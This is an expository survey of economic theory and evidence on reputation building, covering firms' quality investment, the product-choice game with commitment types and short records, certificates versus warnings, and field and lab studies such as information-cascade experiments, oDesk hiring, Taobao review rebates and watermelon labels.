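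The firm's incentives depend on how customers learn. Suppose they learn only from breakthroughs, such as a successful drug trial, which only good products have. A breakthrough raises the firm's reputation to 1. This is worth most to a firm with a poor reputation, so the firm invests when its reputation is low and stops when it is high. Now suppose customers learn only from breakdowns, such as exploding batteries, which only bad products have. A breakdown reduces the firm's reputation to 0, so a firm with a good reputation has the most to lose. The firm therefore invests when its reputation is high and stops when it is low.

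| How customers learn | When the firm invests | What happens to its reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughs that prove quality is high | At low reputations | Jumps to 1 after a breakthrough, then declines until the next |
| Breakdowns that prove quality is low | At high reputations | Ends at 0 or 1 |
| News that is never conclusive, with a low cost of investing | Below a high cut-off | Drifts towards the cut-off |

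Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that when news is inconclusive and investing is cheap, a firm stops investing only when its reputation is near the top. The immediate dividends are small at both extremes, because opinions barely move when customers are almost certain, which might suggest the inverted U of the 2025 draft. But if customers expect a firm with a terrible reputation to invest, its reputation gradually recovers and reaches the middle, where news has a large effect, so the firm invests now for those later dividends. A firm near the top that customers expect to invest would stay there, where news hardly matters.

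In one of their examples, the firm invests at every reputation below 0.900 when the cost of investing is 0.01. When the cost is 0.06, their simulations also produce an equilibrium in which it invests only at reputations between 0.910 and 0.958. This is the kind of single interior range that Lukyanov and colleagues predicted, although it lies close to the top of the reputation scale. Investing is efficient in this example at any cost below 0.5, so the firm invests far too little.

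A more patient firm is more willing to invest in quality. Suppose customers learn about quality only from breakdowns, which bad products suffer at a rate of 1, and technology shocks also arrive at a rate of 1. With an interest rate of 1, a firm with a perfect reputation invests only if the cost is below 0.25, although investing is efficient up to 0.5. With an interest rate of 0.1, these figures rise to about 0.83 and 0.91. The patient firm comes much closer to the efficient decision because it puts more weight on the future profits it would lose after a breakdown.

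Persistent quality also protects investment from a problem in Mailath and Samuelson's model of competent and incompetent firms. Customers there pay for a reputation only if they expect competent firms to work. Once beliefs are nearly settled, the best-regarded firms stop working. Firms just below them then have less reason to catch up, so they stop too, and the same reasoning applies to the firms below them. If quality lasts, a firm gains from investing even when customers expect it to slack later, because its product will still be good.

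As φ grows, quality lasts for less time, and the model approaches one in which the firm chooses quality afresh for each customer, as in the 2025 draft. In this limit, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that investment disappears if customers learn from breakthroughs but can survive if they learn from breakdowns. With breakthroughs, if customers expect the firm to invest only when its reputation is below some cut-off, its reputation quickly returns to that cut-off whatever its news, so good news has no lasting effect. With breakdowns, the firm keeps investing because a single piece of bad news can push it into a range where customers expect no effort and its reputation never recovers.

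*A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2022) models a firm that is uncertain about its own quality and leaves the market if breakthroughs don't come. Investment has a single peak as a function of the time since the last breakthrough. It is low just after a breakthrough, rises as the firm's reputation fades, and falls again as the firm approaches exit, when it has little time left to profit from a better product.

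## When patience slows learning about a strategic seller

Suppose buyers think the seller may be a commitment type, who always supplies high quality. A strategic seller knows her own type, so she learns nothing about herself from her sales and has no reason to experiment for information. But she affects how fast buyers learn, because supplying high quality makes her look committed. Patience helps her if buyers can see her whole record, because a reputation costs money now and pays off later. If they see only her recent conduct, greater patience can slow their learning so much that she gains nothing.

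The standard example is the product-choice game. In each period, a new buyer chooses either a premium version of the seller's product, which requires trusting her, or a safer standard version. At the same time, the seller chooses high or low quality. The payoffs below come from the 2020 draft of Pei's paper.

| | Buyer trusts | Buyer plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | Seller 2, buyer 1 | Seller −1, buyer 0 |
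| Low quality | Seller 3, buyer −1 | Seller 0, buyer 0 |

High quality always costs the seller 1, and a buyer trusts her if high quality is at least as likely as low. In a single round, a strategic seller would supply low quality, the buyer would play safe, and both would earn 0. If she could publicly commit herself to high quality, she would earn 2, her commitment payoff. (The payoffs in this section are discounted averages per period.)

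Repeating the game does not by itself give buyers a reason to trust the seller. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, point out that if buyers are certain she is strategic, the game looks the same after a hundred periods of high quality as it did at the start. In some equilibria a patient seller earns her commitment payoff, and in others buyers never trust her.

### A limited number of surprises

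Levine and Fudenberg (1989) showed in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* that a small chance that the seller is committed rules out the bad equilibria. Suppose buyers see her full record and initially think there is a 5% chance that she is committed. Call this probability her reputation, μ, and let h be the total probability that a buyer gives to high quality, from either type. If she then supplies high quality, Bayes' rule raises her reputation to μ/h.

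A buyer plays safe only if h, the probability of high quality, is at most one half, so the seller's reputation at least doubles each time a buyer plays safe and she supplies high quality. If it starts at 5%, it rises to at least 10%, then 20%, 40% and 80%. At 80%, no buyer would play safe, because the commitment type alone makes high quality at least 80% likely. A seller who starts at 5% and always supplies high quality therefore meets at most four buyers who play safe. In general, the number n of such buyers satisfies 2ⁿ ≤ 1/μ, where μ is her initial reputation.

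She does worst if all of these buyers come first. She then loses 1 on each of them and earns 2 from everyone else, for an average of 3δ⁴ − 1. A strategic seller can always imitate the commitment type, so she earns at least this much in every equilibrium.

| Discount factor | Guaranteed payoff, initial reputation 5% | Guaranteed payoff, initial reputation one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.44 | 0.13 |
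| 0.99 | 1.88 | 1.48 |
| 0.999 | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Even at one in a million, no more than 19 buyers can play safe. When quality was fixed, a more patient seller waited for slightly more buyers before she stopped learning. Here the limit does not depend on her patience, so the cost of reaching it becomes negligible as δ approaches 1.

Buyers may never learn the seller's type, because they would also trust a strategic seller if they expected her to supply high quality. The argument limits only how often buyers can be both pessimistic and wrong.

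It also requires later buyers to see what quality she supplied to a buyer who played safe. If playing safe meant buying nothing, an honest seller might never get the chance to surprise anyone. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs modifying when players move in turn, because different strategies can then look the same to observers.

### When the record is noisy

*Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992), by the same two economists, extends the result to buyers who see only noisy evidence of quality, as long as enough evidence would identify the seller's conduct. Mailath and Samuelson present a later proof by Olivier Gossner, which bounds the buyers' total forecasting error instead of counting their surprises.

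Suppose each sale produces a public review, which is good with probability 0.7 if quality was high and 0.3 if it was low. Buyers believe with probability at least μ that the seller is committed to high quality, so the probability they give any sequence of reviews is at least μ times its probability under the commitment type. Dividing the commitment type's probability by the buyers' and taking the logarithm therefore gives at most ln(1/μ), or about 3.0 at a reputation of 5%. If the seller always supplies high quality, the expected value of this logarithm equals the expected sum of the buyers' forecasting errors, each measured by relative entropy, so these errors add up to at most 3.0 on average.

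A buyer who plays safe expects a good review with probability at most 0.5, but the true probability for an honest seller is 0.7. The error is at least

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082.

On average, therefore, at most 3.0/0.082, or about 36, buyers can play safe. If buyers saw quality perfectly, each error would be at least ln 2, or 0.69, which gives the earlier limit of four. Noise raises the limit, but the limit still does not depend on the discount factor.

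Reputation can even let the seller earn more than she could in any equilibrium where buyers know she is strategic. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) gives an example with slightly different payoffs, where she earns 2 from honest dealing with trusting buyers and 1 if neither side makes an effort. If buyers know she is strategic and reviews are as noisy as those above, the paper's formula caps her payoff at 1.25, however patient she is. If there is a small chance that she is committed, a patient enough seller earns nearly 2.

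### Buyers who see only the latest conduct

Pei keeps the commitment type but shortens the record of the seller's past quality. Each buyer sees what earlier buyers chose, but sees quality from only the last K periods. In a village market, for instance, people can easily see where their neighbours shop, but have time to ask only a few of them about the quality of the goods.

Take K = 1 and an initial reputation of 5%. The equilibrium in the draft has two phases:

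- In the distrustful phase, where play begins, a buyer plays safe if the seller's last product was bad. If it was good, the buyer trusts her with a small probability r. While buyers play safe, a strategic seller supplies high quality a quarter of the time.
- In the trusting phase, which begins when the first buyer trusts her, she always supplies high quality and buyers always trust her. If she ever supplied low quality, buyers would stop trusting her for good.

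(A public random draw decides whether trust begins, so the seller knows when to supply high quality for certain.)

Playing safe is reasonable for a buyer in the distrustful phase. A committed seller is four times as likely as a strategic one to supply a high-quality product, so seeing one raises the seller's reputation from 5% to about 17%. Since a strategic seller supplies high quality only a quarter of the time, the total probability of high quality is then about 38%, which is too low to justify the buyer taking the risk.

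For a strategic seller to mix between high and low quality, both must be worth the same to her. Low quality leaves her in the distrustful phase with a payoff of 0. High quality costs 1 today and brings a chance r of earning 2 per period from tomorrow on, so

−(1−δ) + δ × r × 2 = 0, which gives r = (1−δ)/(2δ).

The more patient she is, the less buyers respond to good conduct.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Chance of trust after a good product | Average number of buyers who play safe with an honest seller |
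|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 periods | 2.6% | 38 |
| 0.99 | 100 periods | 0.5% | 198 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 periods | 0.05% | 1,998 |

A seller who always supplies high quality waits, on average, about twice her effective horizon before anyone trusts her. Weighted by the discount factor, she spends one third of her time with buyers who trust her, earning 2 per period, and two thirds with buyers who don't, losing 1 per period. Her payoff is therefore 2 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 0, the same as if she had never tried. This holds at every discount factor for which the equilibrium exists (one third or above), even though buyers are certain to trust her eventually and she earns 2 in every period from then on.

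### Why buyers cannot respond faster

Suppose the seller's discount factor were 0.999 but buyers still trusted her 2.6% of the time after a good product. An honest seller would wait for 38 buyers, a small part of her horizon, and earn about 1.89. A strategic seller would then strictly prefer to supply high quality. Buyers would expect this, so none would play safe. Distrust can last only if the reward for supplying high quality just covers its cost, and a more patient seller needs a smaller chance of future trust to make the effort worthwhile.

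This is also how the equilibrium stays within the budget for forecasting errors. Later buyers learn about the seller's older conduct only from the choices of buyers who saw it, and those choices reveal little about quality when they hardly respond to it. At δ = 0.95, each buyer who plays safe uses less than 0.02 of the budget of 3.0, and at δ = 0.999 less than 0.0004. The errors shrink in proportion to 1−δ, so the budget allows more of these buyers as the seller becomes more patient.

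An honest seller may see her reputation fall. At δ = 0.95, a buyer who has just seen a good product puts her reputation at about 17% near the start, but at only about 9% after another 38 buyers have played safe. Each safe choice is weak evidence that the product before it was bad, and the current buyer cannot check whether it was.

The market also has an equilibrium in which play starts in the trusting phase and the seller earns 2. But she no longer has the guarantee that she had with a full record. Buyers also do badly in the distrustful equilibrium, since they earn 0 for a long time when they could have earned 1.

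Patient buyers may withhold cooperation for a different reason. Pei's draft describes a 1997 model by Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas in which a single buyer, as patient as the seller, can see everything the seller has done. The buyer is nearly sure that she will behave well today but still does not cooperate, because if she turned out to be strategic, the two would be stuck with the bad outcome forever. Pei's buyers care only about the present, so their distrust does not come from this fear.

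### Losing a reputation and rebuilding it

The published version of Pei's paper does not use the public random draw. Each buyer looks at the previous buyer's choice and the previous product's quality, and usually copies the previous buyer. The table gives the probabilities for the same payoffs at δ = 0.95.

| Last buyer | Last product | Chance that the next buyer trusts the seller |
|---|---|---|
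| Played safe | Bad | 0 |
| Played safe | Good | 2.6% |
| Trusted | Bad | 97.4% |
| Trusted | Good | 100% |

If the current buyer trusts the seller, the seller's prospects are worth 2 whichever quality she supplies, because the extra 1 she earns from a bad product exactly offsets the small risk of losing the next buyer's trust. If the current buyer plays safe, the seller's prospects are worth 0 either way. She is therefore willing to switch between good and bad products.

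Pei attributes the failure to this pattern because a buyer who sees one good product cannot tell a committed seller from a strategic one who has recently rebuilt her reputation and is about to exploit it. A single bad product would permanently expose her as strategic if buyers saw her full record, but it soon drops out of a short one.

Short memory alone does not cause the problem. Suppose buyers see the last product's quality but not what other buyers chose or how long the seller has been in business, and high quality costs her less when the buyer trusts her than when the buyer plays safe. Pei proves that a patient seller then earns close to her commitment payoff in every equilibrium. Buyers trust her more often after a good product, which makes high quality cheaper for her to supply at that point, so she may want to exploit her reputation or to rebuild it, but never both. If buyers can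 see each other's choices, they can respond differently to the same last product, and this argument fails.

In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022), Pei also proves a positive result for buyers who see only a summary of the seller's last K actions that omits their order.

A longer but still finite record does not restore the guarantee for every initial reputation. But it makes the bad equilibrium harder to sustain, because a buyer who sees K good products in a row has more reason to think that the seller is committed. In this game, Pei's published construction requires the initial odds of commitment to be at most (1/3)^(K+1), which is 1/9 for K = 1, 1/81 for K = 3, and about 1/177,000 for K = 10. The draft's conclusion that modest improvements in record-keeping are ineffective holds only where buyers were extremely suspicious to begin with.

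### Why certificates work and warnings do not

Pei also considers giving buyers some evidence about the product in front of them. Each buyer sees a private signal of its quality before choosing, and later buyers see only the choice. If the seller has just two possible actions, the result is sharp. Suppose some signal can arise only from high quality. A patient enough seller then earns close to her commitment payoff in every equilibrium, however low her initial reputation. If there is no such signal, and the commitment type is rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which she earns 0. (The published version also covers cases with infinitely many possible signals, where arbitrarily strong evidence of high quality is enough.)

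Suppose a regulator inspects 10% of products at random and certifies the good ones. A buyer who sees a certificate knows the product is good and trusts the seller, whatever other buyers have done. At least one buyer in ten therefore trusts an honest seller, while a seller of bad products is trusted only by buyers who would trust her without a certificate. Buyers' choices now provide at least a fixed amount of information about quality, however patient the seller is.

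The budget argument shows how much this helps. Suppose buyers see earlier choices but none of the seller's past products, and her initial reputation is again 5%. In any period when a buyer without a certificate would definitely play safe, the forecasting error is at least 0.018, so there can be at most about 166 such periods on average. That many periods matter little to a seller with a horizon of 10,000, but the benefit may come too late for a seller with δ = 0.95 or 0.99.

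Now suppose the regulator inspects the same number of products but only issues warnings about the bad ones. Good products never get a warning, and only 10% of bad products do. If a buyer thinks a product has a 40% chance of being high quality, seeing no warning raises that to only about 43%, so the buyer still plays safe. A buyer who sees a warning also plays safe. Since everyone makes the same choice, later buyers learn nothing about the quality of the current product.

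Suspicious buyers already play safe, so a warning only reinforces that choice, but a certificate gives them a reason to take a risk. More inspections would make the absence of a warning more reassuring, but sufficiently suspicious buyers would still play safe as long as some bad products escape detection. They would also play safe if sellers could forge certificates, because a bad product might carry one.

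With three or more levels of quality, a signal that proves the seller chose the right one may not be enough to guarantee her commitment payoff. In one of Pei's examples, the seller can supply poor, medium or excellent quality, and her best commitment is to medium quality, which earns her 2. One signal arises only from medium quality. Another arises from both excellent and poor quality, and buyers who see it trust her because an excellent product would be worth so much to them. In the equilibrium Pei constructs, a strategic seller mixes all three levels so that buyers trust her two thirds of the time, as often as they trust a committed seller. The buyers' choices therefore reveal nothing about her type, and she earns only 1. The guarantee holds if higher quality always makes higher signals relatively more likely and payoffs meet some further conditions.

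### Good in the long run, bad in the present

In earlier sections, learning could stop in a cascade. Pei proves that this cannot explain the seller's low payoff here, because buyers can never permanently settle on playing safe while they think she might be committed. If they did, a strategic seller would have no reason to supply high quality. A single good product would then prove she was committed, and the next buyer would trust her.

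A related argument limits how badly an honest seller can do in the long run. Suppose buyers see all earlier choices and the last K products. When she supplies high quality, there are two possibilities. If a strategic seller would not have done the same, the next K buyers know that she is committed and trust her. Otherwise, a strategic seller must have had something to gain from high quality, so the next K buyers' choices must depend on it. Those choices then give all later buyers some evidence about her type, and this can happen only so often before they are convinced. Her undiscounted average payoff is therefore at least

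[K/(K+1)] × 2 + [1/(K+1)] × (−1).

This is 0.5 for K = 1 and 1.7 for K = 9. It holds at every discount factor, even in equilibria where her discounted payoff is 0. An undiscounted average ignores any finite delay, however long, but the delay in the distrustful equilibrium grows as fast as the seller's horizon. (If buyers see only a limited number of earlier choices, even the long-run guarantee can fail.)

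Cripps and colleagues find that when buyers have a complete but noisy record, a patient seller's discounted payoff is high at the start, but her reputation does not last. They prove that if she is strategic, buyers almost surely discover this eventually. The result applies when supplying high quality would not be an equilibrium of the one-period game and either quality can produce any review.

The reasoning is simplest for equilibria in which behaviour depends only on the seller's reputation. If buyers were certain that a strategic seller would supply high quality, reviews would not change her reputation, so she would have no reason to pay for it. She must therefore supply low quality some of the time, and reviews gradually reveal this. In other equilibria, Cripps and colleagues argue, buyers' beliefs eventually settle, and one more review then hardly changes them. A single lapse therefore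 does her almost no harm, but many lapses reveal that she is strategic.

Noise is essential to this result. If buyers saw quality perfectly, one bad product would reveal the seller's type and she could lose their trust forever, so she might keep up her reputation indefinitely. In *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), Cripps and colleagues later extended their work to reputations that the seller cannot observe.

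The earlier guarantee still holds because it applies at the start of the game, for a given initial reputation as the discount factor approaches 1. Cripps and colleagues instead fix the discount factor and follow the seller over time. With the noisy reviews above and δ = 0.99, the budget argument guarantees her an average of about 0.9 when her reputation is 5%. The guarantee falls to 0.3 at a reputation of 1% and to zero at about 0.4%, and a strategic seller's reputation eventually drops below that level.

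Buyers may therefore care how early or late they buy. Cripps and colleagues show that, under a continuity condition, some equilibria almost always end with a strategic seller and her buyers repeating the one-period outcome of low quality and no trust. They conclude that a model of lasting reputations needs some way to renew buyers' uncertainty, such as letting the seller's type change occasionally.

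### When slow learning helps the seller

In all these models, the commitment type supplies high quality however tempting it is to cheat. Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, removes this type and assumes that every seller is tempted to cheat. A buyer first decides whether to trust the seller. If the buyer trusts her, the seller earns 1 by supplying low quality or 1−θ by supplying high quality, where θ is her cost of supplying high quality. If not, both earn 0. Buyers see all past outcomes but do not know her cost, and they trust her only if the probability of high quality is at least γ.

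If buyers knew her cost, a seller could earn at most 1−θ. She would do better if she could commit to high quality with probability γ, just enough to keep buyers' trust, which would earn her 1−γθ. Pei shows that if buyers are uncertain about her cost, the most a very patient seller can earn is 1−γθ times a multiplier that is the same for every type. The seller with the lowest possible cost, θ₁, gains nothing from the uncertainty and earns 1−θ₁, so the multiplier must be

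(1−θ₁)/(1−γθ₁).

Suppose γ is one half and the seller's cost is either 0.2 or 0.6. The multiplier is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The high-cost seller can earn up to 0.62, compared with 0.4 if buyers knew her cost. If buyers also thought her cost might be 0.01, she could earn nearly 0.70. In the limit, the probability of that low cost does not matter, as long as it is positive.

To earn this much, the high-cost seller has to exploit buyers' trust repeatedly without revealing her type. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, the lowest-cost seller also supplies low quality sometimes. A bad product is therefore only mild evidence of a high cost, and a seller who has damaged her reputation can rebuild it with good products. When buyers are nearly certain that the seller's cost is low, a high-cost seller always supplies low quality. Her reputation during this phase depends only on how many good and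 bad products she has supplied, not on their order.

In this equilibrium, the learning phase lasts longer on average when the seller is more patient. Buyers trust her while they learn, so a high-cost seller profits for as long as they remain unsure, whereas slow learning in the distrustful equilibrium made an honest seller wait too long for trust. Each time she sells a bad product, she reveals a little about herself. A more patient seller must sell more bad products to reach the same average payoff, so each one has to reveal less.

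In every equilibrium that is best for the seller, the long-run share of good products is at least γ for the lowest-cost seller, at most γ for the highest-cost seller, and exactly γ for a seller whose cost is in between. In the example, γ is one half.

These payoffs are the most a seller can earn, whereas Levine and Fudenberg found the least she can expect. Patience does not guarantee her anything in this market, because if buyers never trust her, she never gets to show them a good product and earns 0 whatever her cost.

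## Evidence from laboratories and markets

A seller has a reason to experiment only if later buyers respond to what earlier buyers did. Economists have tested many times in the laboratory whether they do, usually without including a seller. They have also studied real sellers and workers who needed a first sale or a first job to show what they could do. Evidence on how patience affects a seller's prices is much scarcer.

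### How reliably people follow the crowd

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the herding model into a guessing game. Each participant privately saw one draw from an urn, learned the earlier guesses, and then publicly guessed which of two urns the draw came from, earning money if correct. The decision is like buying or refusing a product worth 1 or 0 at a fixed price of 0.5. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the model predicts them.

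But participants did not follow the crowd as consistently as the model requires. In *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007) report results for groups of six whose signals were correct two thirds of the time. Participants went against a cascade more than 25% of the time when their signals contradicted it, and nearly 5% of the time when their signals agreed with it.

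These departures carry information. Suppose the rates are 25% and 5%, and everyone knows them. During a buying cascade, each further purchase multiplies the odds of high quality by about 1.08, and each refusal divides them by about 1.57. If the product is good, the public log-odds rise on average about 7% as fast as they would if every decision revealed a signal. A seller who cut her price to sell to everyone would therefore lose a few sales, and her buyers would keep learning slowly.

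Six people are too few to show whether cascades last, so Goeree and colleagues ran the game with 20 and 40.

| Signal precision | People in a sequence | Sequences | Cascades that lasted to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 20 | 116 | 5 |
| 5/9 | 40 | 56 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 20 | 90 | 12 |
| 2/3 | 40 | 60 | 8 |

In the standard model, almost every sequence of this length should end in a cascade that never breaks, but in the experiment a cascade broke in 297 of the 322 sequences. The person who broke it had a contrary signal 84% of the time. New cascades often formed afterwards, and those that changed direction usually switched from the wrong answer to the right one.

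Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when they would lose more by them, and take the mistakes of others into account. Every choice then reveals something about the chooser's signal, and the public belief eventually converges to the truth. Their estimates also suggest that people give too little weight to the public belief and more to their own signals, which makes the group learn somewhat faster.

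In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) found that participants in 13 experiments relied too heavily on their own signals. On average, they went against their signals only when the odds that those signals were wrong exceeded two to one. Someone trying to guess correctly should do so as soon as the odds exceed one to one.

In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) show that part of this apparent stubbornness came from the way Weizsäcker measured it. He estimated the benefit of following others partly from how often signals were right in the data, although participants knew the signals' true precision. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true precision instead, on a dataset of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people that largely overlaps with his.

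| | Weizsäcker's estimate | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct decisions when following others was best | 44% | 60% |
| Chance of being wrong at which half of participants abandon their signals | 68% | 61% |

When their own signals were the better guide, participants followed them 92% of the time. They earned 93% of what the best choices would have paid in these cases, and 87% when they should have followed others. Participants did rely too much on their own signals, but this reduced their earnings less than Weizsäcker's figures suggest.

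It matters more to a monopolist, who must persuade buyers with low signals in order to sell to everyone. A 61% chance of being wrong corresponds to odds of about 1.56 to one. As a rough extrapolation, suppose a buyer with a low signal requires the odds of high quality to be 1.56 times the odds that would normally justify the price. In the running example, the pooling price after four net sales then falls from 0.927 to 0.890, and a seller with a discount factor of 0.95 does better to wait for a fifth net sale before selling to everyone. This assumes that the same factor applies at every price and that buyers with high signals still pay the full revealing price.

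### Popular dishes in Beijing

People outside the laboratory may copy others for reasons unrelated to learning, such as noticing popular products more easily or wanting to fit in. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, observed substantial cascades when they paid participants for conforming.

Cai, Chen and Fang (2009), in *Observational Learning*, ran an experiment at a Sichuan restaurant chain in Beijing to distinguish the effect of learning from other diners' choices from the effect of noticing a dish on display. The menu had about 60 hot dishes. At five branches, some tables displayed the previous week's five best-selling dishes. At four other branches, some tables displayed five "sample dishes", which included the top three but did not identify them as popular. The remaining tables at each branch had no display. The data cover 12,895 bills from October 2006, including a week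 before the displays appeared.

Diners at tables without a display ordered each of the top five dishes about 16% of the time. Cai and colleagues estimate that the ranking raised this by two to three percentage points, a relative increase of 13% to 20%. Listing dishes as samples had no significant effect, so diners were probably responding to the information that others had chosen these dishes. The ranking also made diners more satisfied with their meals, and there is modest evidence that it had a larger effect on people who rarely ate at the chain and presumably knew less about its food.

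The effect is far from a cascade, since each top dish was still absent from more than 80% of bills. Diners have different tastes and can order several dishes, unlike the buyers in the simplest models.

The restaurant experiment also did not test whether diners allowed for the possibility that a dish is popular partly because it is cheap, which is the part of the theory that matters most for pricing. If they don't, secret discounts could work on them as they do on naive buyers in the herding model.

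The chain kept the rankings after the experiment. Its average bill had changed little between the two weeks, so any benefit probably came from happier customers rather than larger orders.

### Who pays for a first trial

The monopolist in the herding model pays for experiments because she will profit from what buyers learn. In a labour market, an employer pays to try out an inexperienced worker, but if the worker performs well and this becomes public, other employers will compete to hire them. The worker then receives much of the benefit, so employers may hire too few inexperienced workers.

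Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, ran an experiment on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work. Pallais advertised data-entry jobs of up to 10 hours and received applications from 3,767 people who asked for $3 an hour or less. Pallais hired 952 of them at random and publicly rated their work on a five-point scale. Half of those hired could receive only a short, uninformative comment with their rating. The other half could also receive details of their speed, accuracy and punctuality if they scored at least four.

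The table gives results for the two months after the experiment, excluding earnings from the experimental job itself.

| Worker | Treatment | Found work | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | Not hired | 12% | $10 |
| Inexperienced | Hired, brief comment | 30% | $27 |
| Experienced | Not hired | 55% | $121 |
| Experienced | Hired, brief comment | 53% | $101 |
| Experienced | Hired, eligible for details | 69% | $187 |

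A single rated job nearly tripled the earnings of inexperienced workers, but one more ordinary rating made no significant difference for experienced workers, who already had a record. Detailed evaluations helped experienced workers, but for inexperienced workers they were not significantly better than brief comments.

The timing suggests that the information mattered more than being hired or gaining practice. Other employers could see immediately that a worker had been hired, but the ratings appeared 9 to 11 days later. During the week of the job, the workers were no more likely than the others to find additional work, but they began to do better as soon as the ratings became public.

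Among highly rated workers, Pallais found that revealing a missed deadline reduced earnings over the next two months by about $35, while revealing that the worker had met the deadline raised them by about $24. Most workers had met it, so the average effect was positive. In Pallais's model, information also raises average earnings because a worker whom employers discover to be bad earns nothing, rather than a negative amount, which limits the loss from bad news. This is the same convexity that makes information valuable to the monopolist.

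Each hire cost Pallais an average of $16.64. Across experienced and inexperienced workers together, a hire raised a worker's earnings by about $20 over two months and $66 over six. Many workers would presumably have paid for such a trial, but oDesk did not allow negative wages. More than half of its employers had only ever offered one job, and few could therefore recover the cost by rehiring the workers who did well. Moscarini and Ottaviani describe competing firms in the same position, none of which would pay for an experiment that benefited its rivals.

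The workers' gains could have come at the expense of others looking for the same jobs. To check, Pallais compared 74 job categories. In the categories the experiment affected most, total employment rose and wages fell relative to the others. Employers therefore seem to have gained too, from a larger supply of workers with known abilities. Under what Pallais considers plausible assumptions, the total benefits exceeded the cost of everyone's time, even though the experimental work had no use. This part of the evidence is weaker because Pallais did not randomly choose which categories to affect.

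### Sellers who buy reviews

On Taobao, a large Chinese online marketplace, sellers can pay for information directly. In 2012, the platform began letting them offer a small rebate to buyers who wrote an informative review. Software judged whether a review was informative, and a negative review earned the same rebate as a positive one.

Li, Tadelis and Zhou (2016), in *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality*, studied nearly seven million transactions by 12,857 sellers of phones, memory cards, cosmetic masks and jeans. They compared each seller's sales of a product in months with and without a rebate. Sales were about 29% higher with the rebate, roughly the effect of a 9% price cut. The average cash rebate was only 1.41 yuan, so buyers were probably responding to more than the money. In the version published in 2020, Li and colleagues put the increase at 36% and found that sellers chose high-quality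 products for rebates, especially products without established feedback.

Rebate adoption fits the idea that information is worth most to a seller with little reputation. When a seller's rating rose by one grade, the odds of offering a rebate on a given product fell by about 16%. But when sellers are compared with each other, those with higher grades used rebates more. Li and colleagues suggest this is because experienced sellers are more familiar with the platform's tools.

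Sellers were also more likely to offer rebates in months when a larger share of their ratings was positive. Li and colleagues interpret this as signalling, since a seller who expects bad reviews has no reason to pay for them. The monopolist in the herding model must have a different motive, because she does not know whether her product is good. The Taobao data therefore support the broad claim that sellers will pay to be reviewed, but provide little evidence about experiments by uninformed sellers.

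Li and colleagues also cite as evidence of signalling a 14% rise in ratings without text, which cannot earn a rebate. These ratings would also rise if sales increased for some other reason, because more buyers would leave ratings of every kind. Sellers chose when to offer rebates, and some may have improved their photographs or promoted the product at the same time. The larger sales effects for phones and jeans than for memory cards fit signalling better, since buyers have more to lose from a bad phone and cannot judge jeans properly before wearing them.

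In Pallais's experiment, an outsider paid for the workers' first trial, and the workers gained. On Taobao, the seller pays for the rebate but gains enough extra sales to make it attractive. Later buyers in both markets benefit without sharing the cost.

*Reputation premium and reputation management* uses data on a quarter of all Taobao sellers and finds that new sellers cut their prices to gain sales and ratings. These cuts lower their revenue at first and make their businesses less likely to survive. Only established sellers earn a substantial return on reputation.

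Low introductory prices fit the models in which sales produce reviews, whereas the monopolist in the herding model starts with a high price. The Taobao evidence does not refute the herding model, because buyers there can read reviews and do not have to infer quality from other buyers' purchases, but it suggests that the model's prediction of high early prices applies to a narrower set of markets.

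### Watermelons and the cost of a credible label

Pei motivates a theory of slow reputation building with evidence from markets for fruit, malaria drugs and milk powder in developing countries, where buyers continue to expect low quality, so sellers gain little from improving it.

Bai (2025), in *Melons as Lemons*, studied watermelon markets in a large Chinese city. Sellers knew much more than their customers about which melons were sweet, but they did not sort them or charge more for better ones. Bai introduced one of two labels in 40 of 60 markets. Some markets received a sticker of a kind that sellers already used widely and often counterfeited, and others received a new laser-cut label on the melon itself. *Melons as Lemons* (2015), a summary of the project, describes this design.

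Bai combined the results with a model of how customers learn, and estimated that customers were slow to raise their opinion of melons with stickers. A seller using stickers would therefore have to supply good melons for a long time before customers paid for the quality. The laser label helped customers learn faster and raised sellers' profits, but a small seller's gain would not cover the fixed cost of the equipment. When Bai withdrew the labels, all the markets returned to their original state.

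These results are consistent with Pei's conclusion that a certificate must be hard to forge to guarantee a patient seller a good reputation, but they do not show that his mechanism caused the distrust. Bai changed the credibility of the labels, but not how much customers saw of each other's choices or how patient sellers were. An unreliable label and an expensive machine could discourage sellers even if customers never saw each other's choices.

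If the labels had given customers a lasting opinion of particular sellers, some of the benefit should have survived without them, but the market returned to its original state. Sellers seem to have needed the label to keep proving the quality of each new batch, although the experiment may also have been too short for them to build reputations that could last without it.

The equipment has a fixed cost, which a larger business could spread over more melons. Based on simulations, *Melons as Lemons* (Bai, 2016) attributes the shortage of good melons to both customers' lack of information and sellers' small size. It suggests that an outside body could improve welfare by subsidising sellers while they build a reputation. Pallais effectively provided such a subsidy on oDesk, where it had a lasting effect because the ratings remained public after the job ended.

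### Patience and prices without a direct test

The theory's central prediction about patience is that the discount factor affects the stopping belief, but none of these studies measures that effect. The cascade experiments have no seller. The Taobao sellers choose their own rebates and prices, but the data do not show how much they value future profit or what they believe about their products. Pallais and Bai changed the available information but not the patience of workers or sellers.

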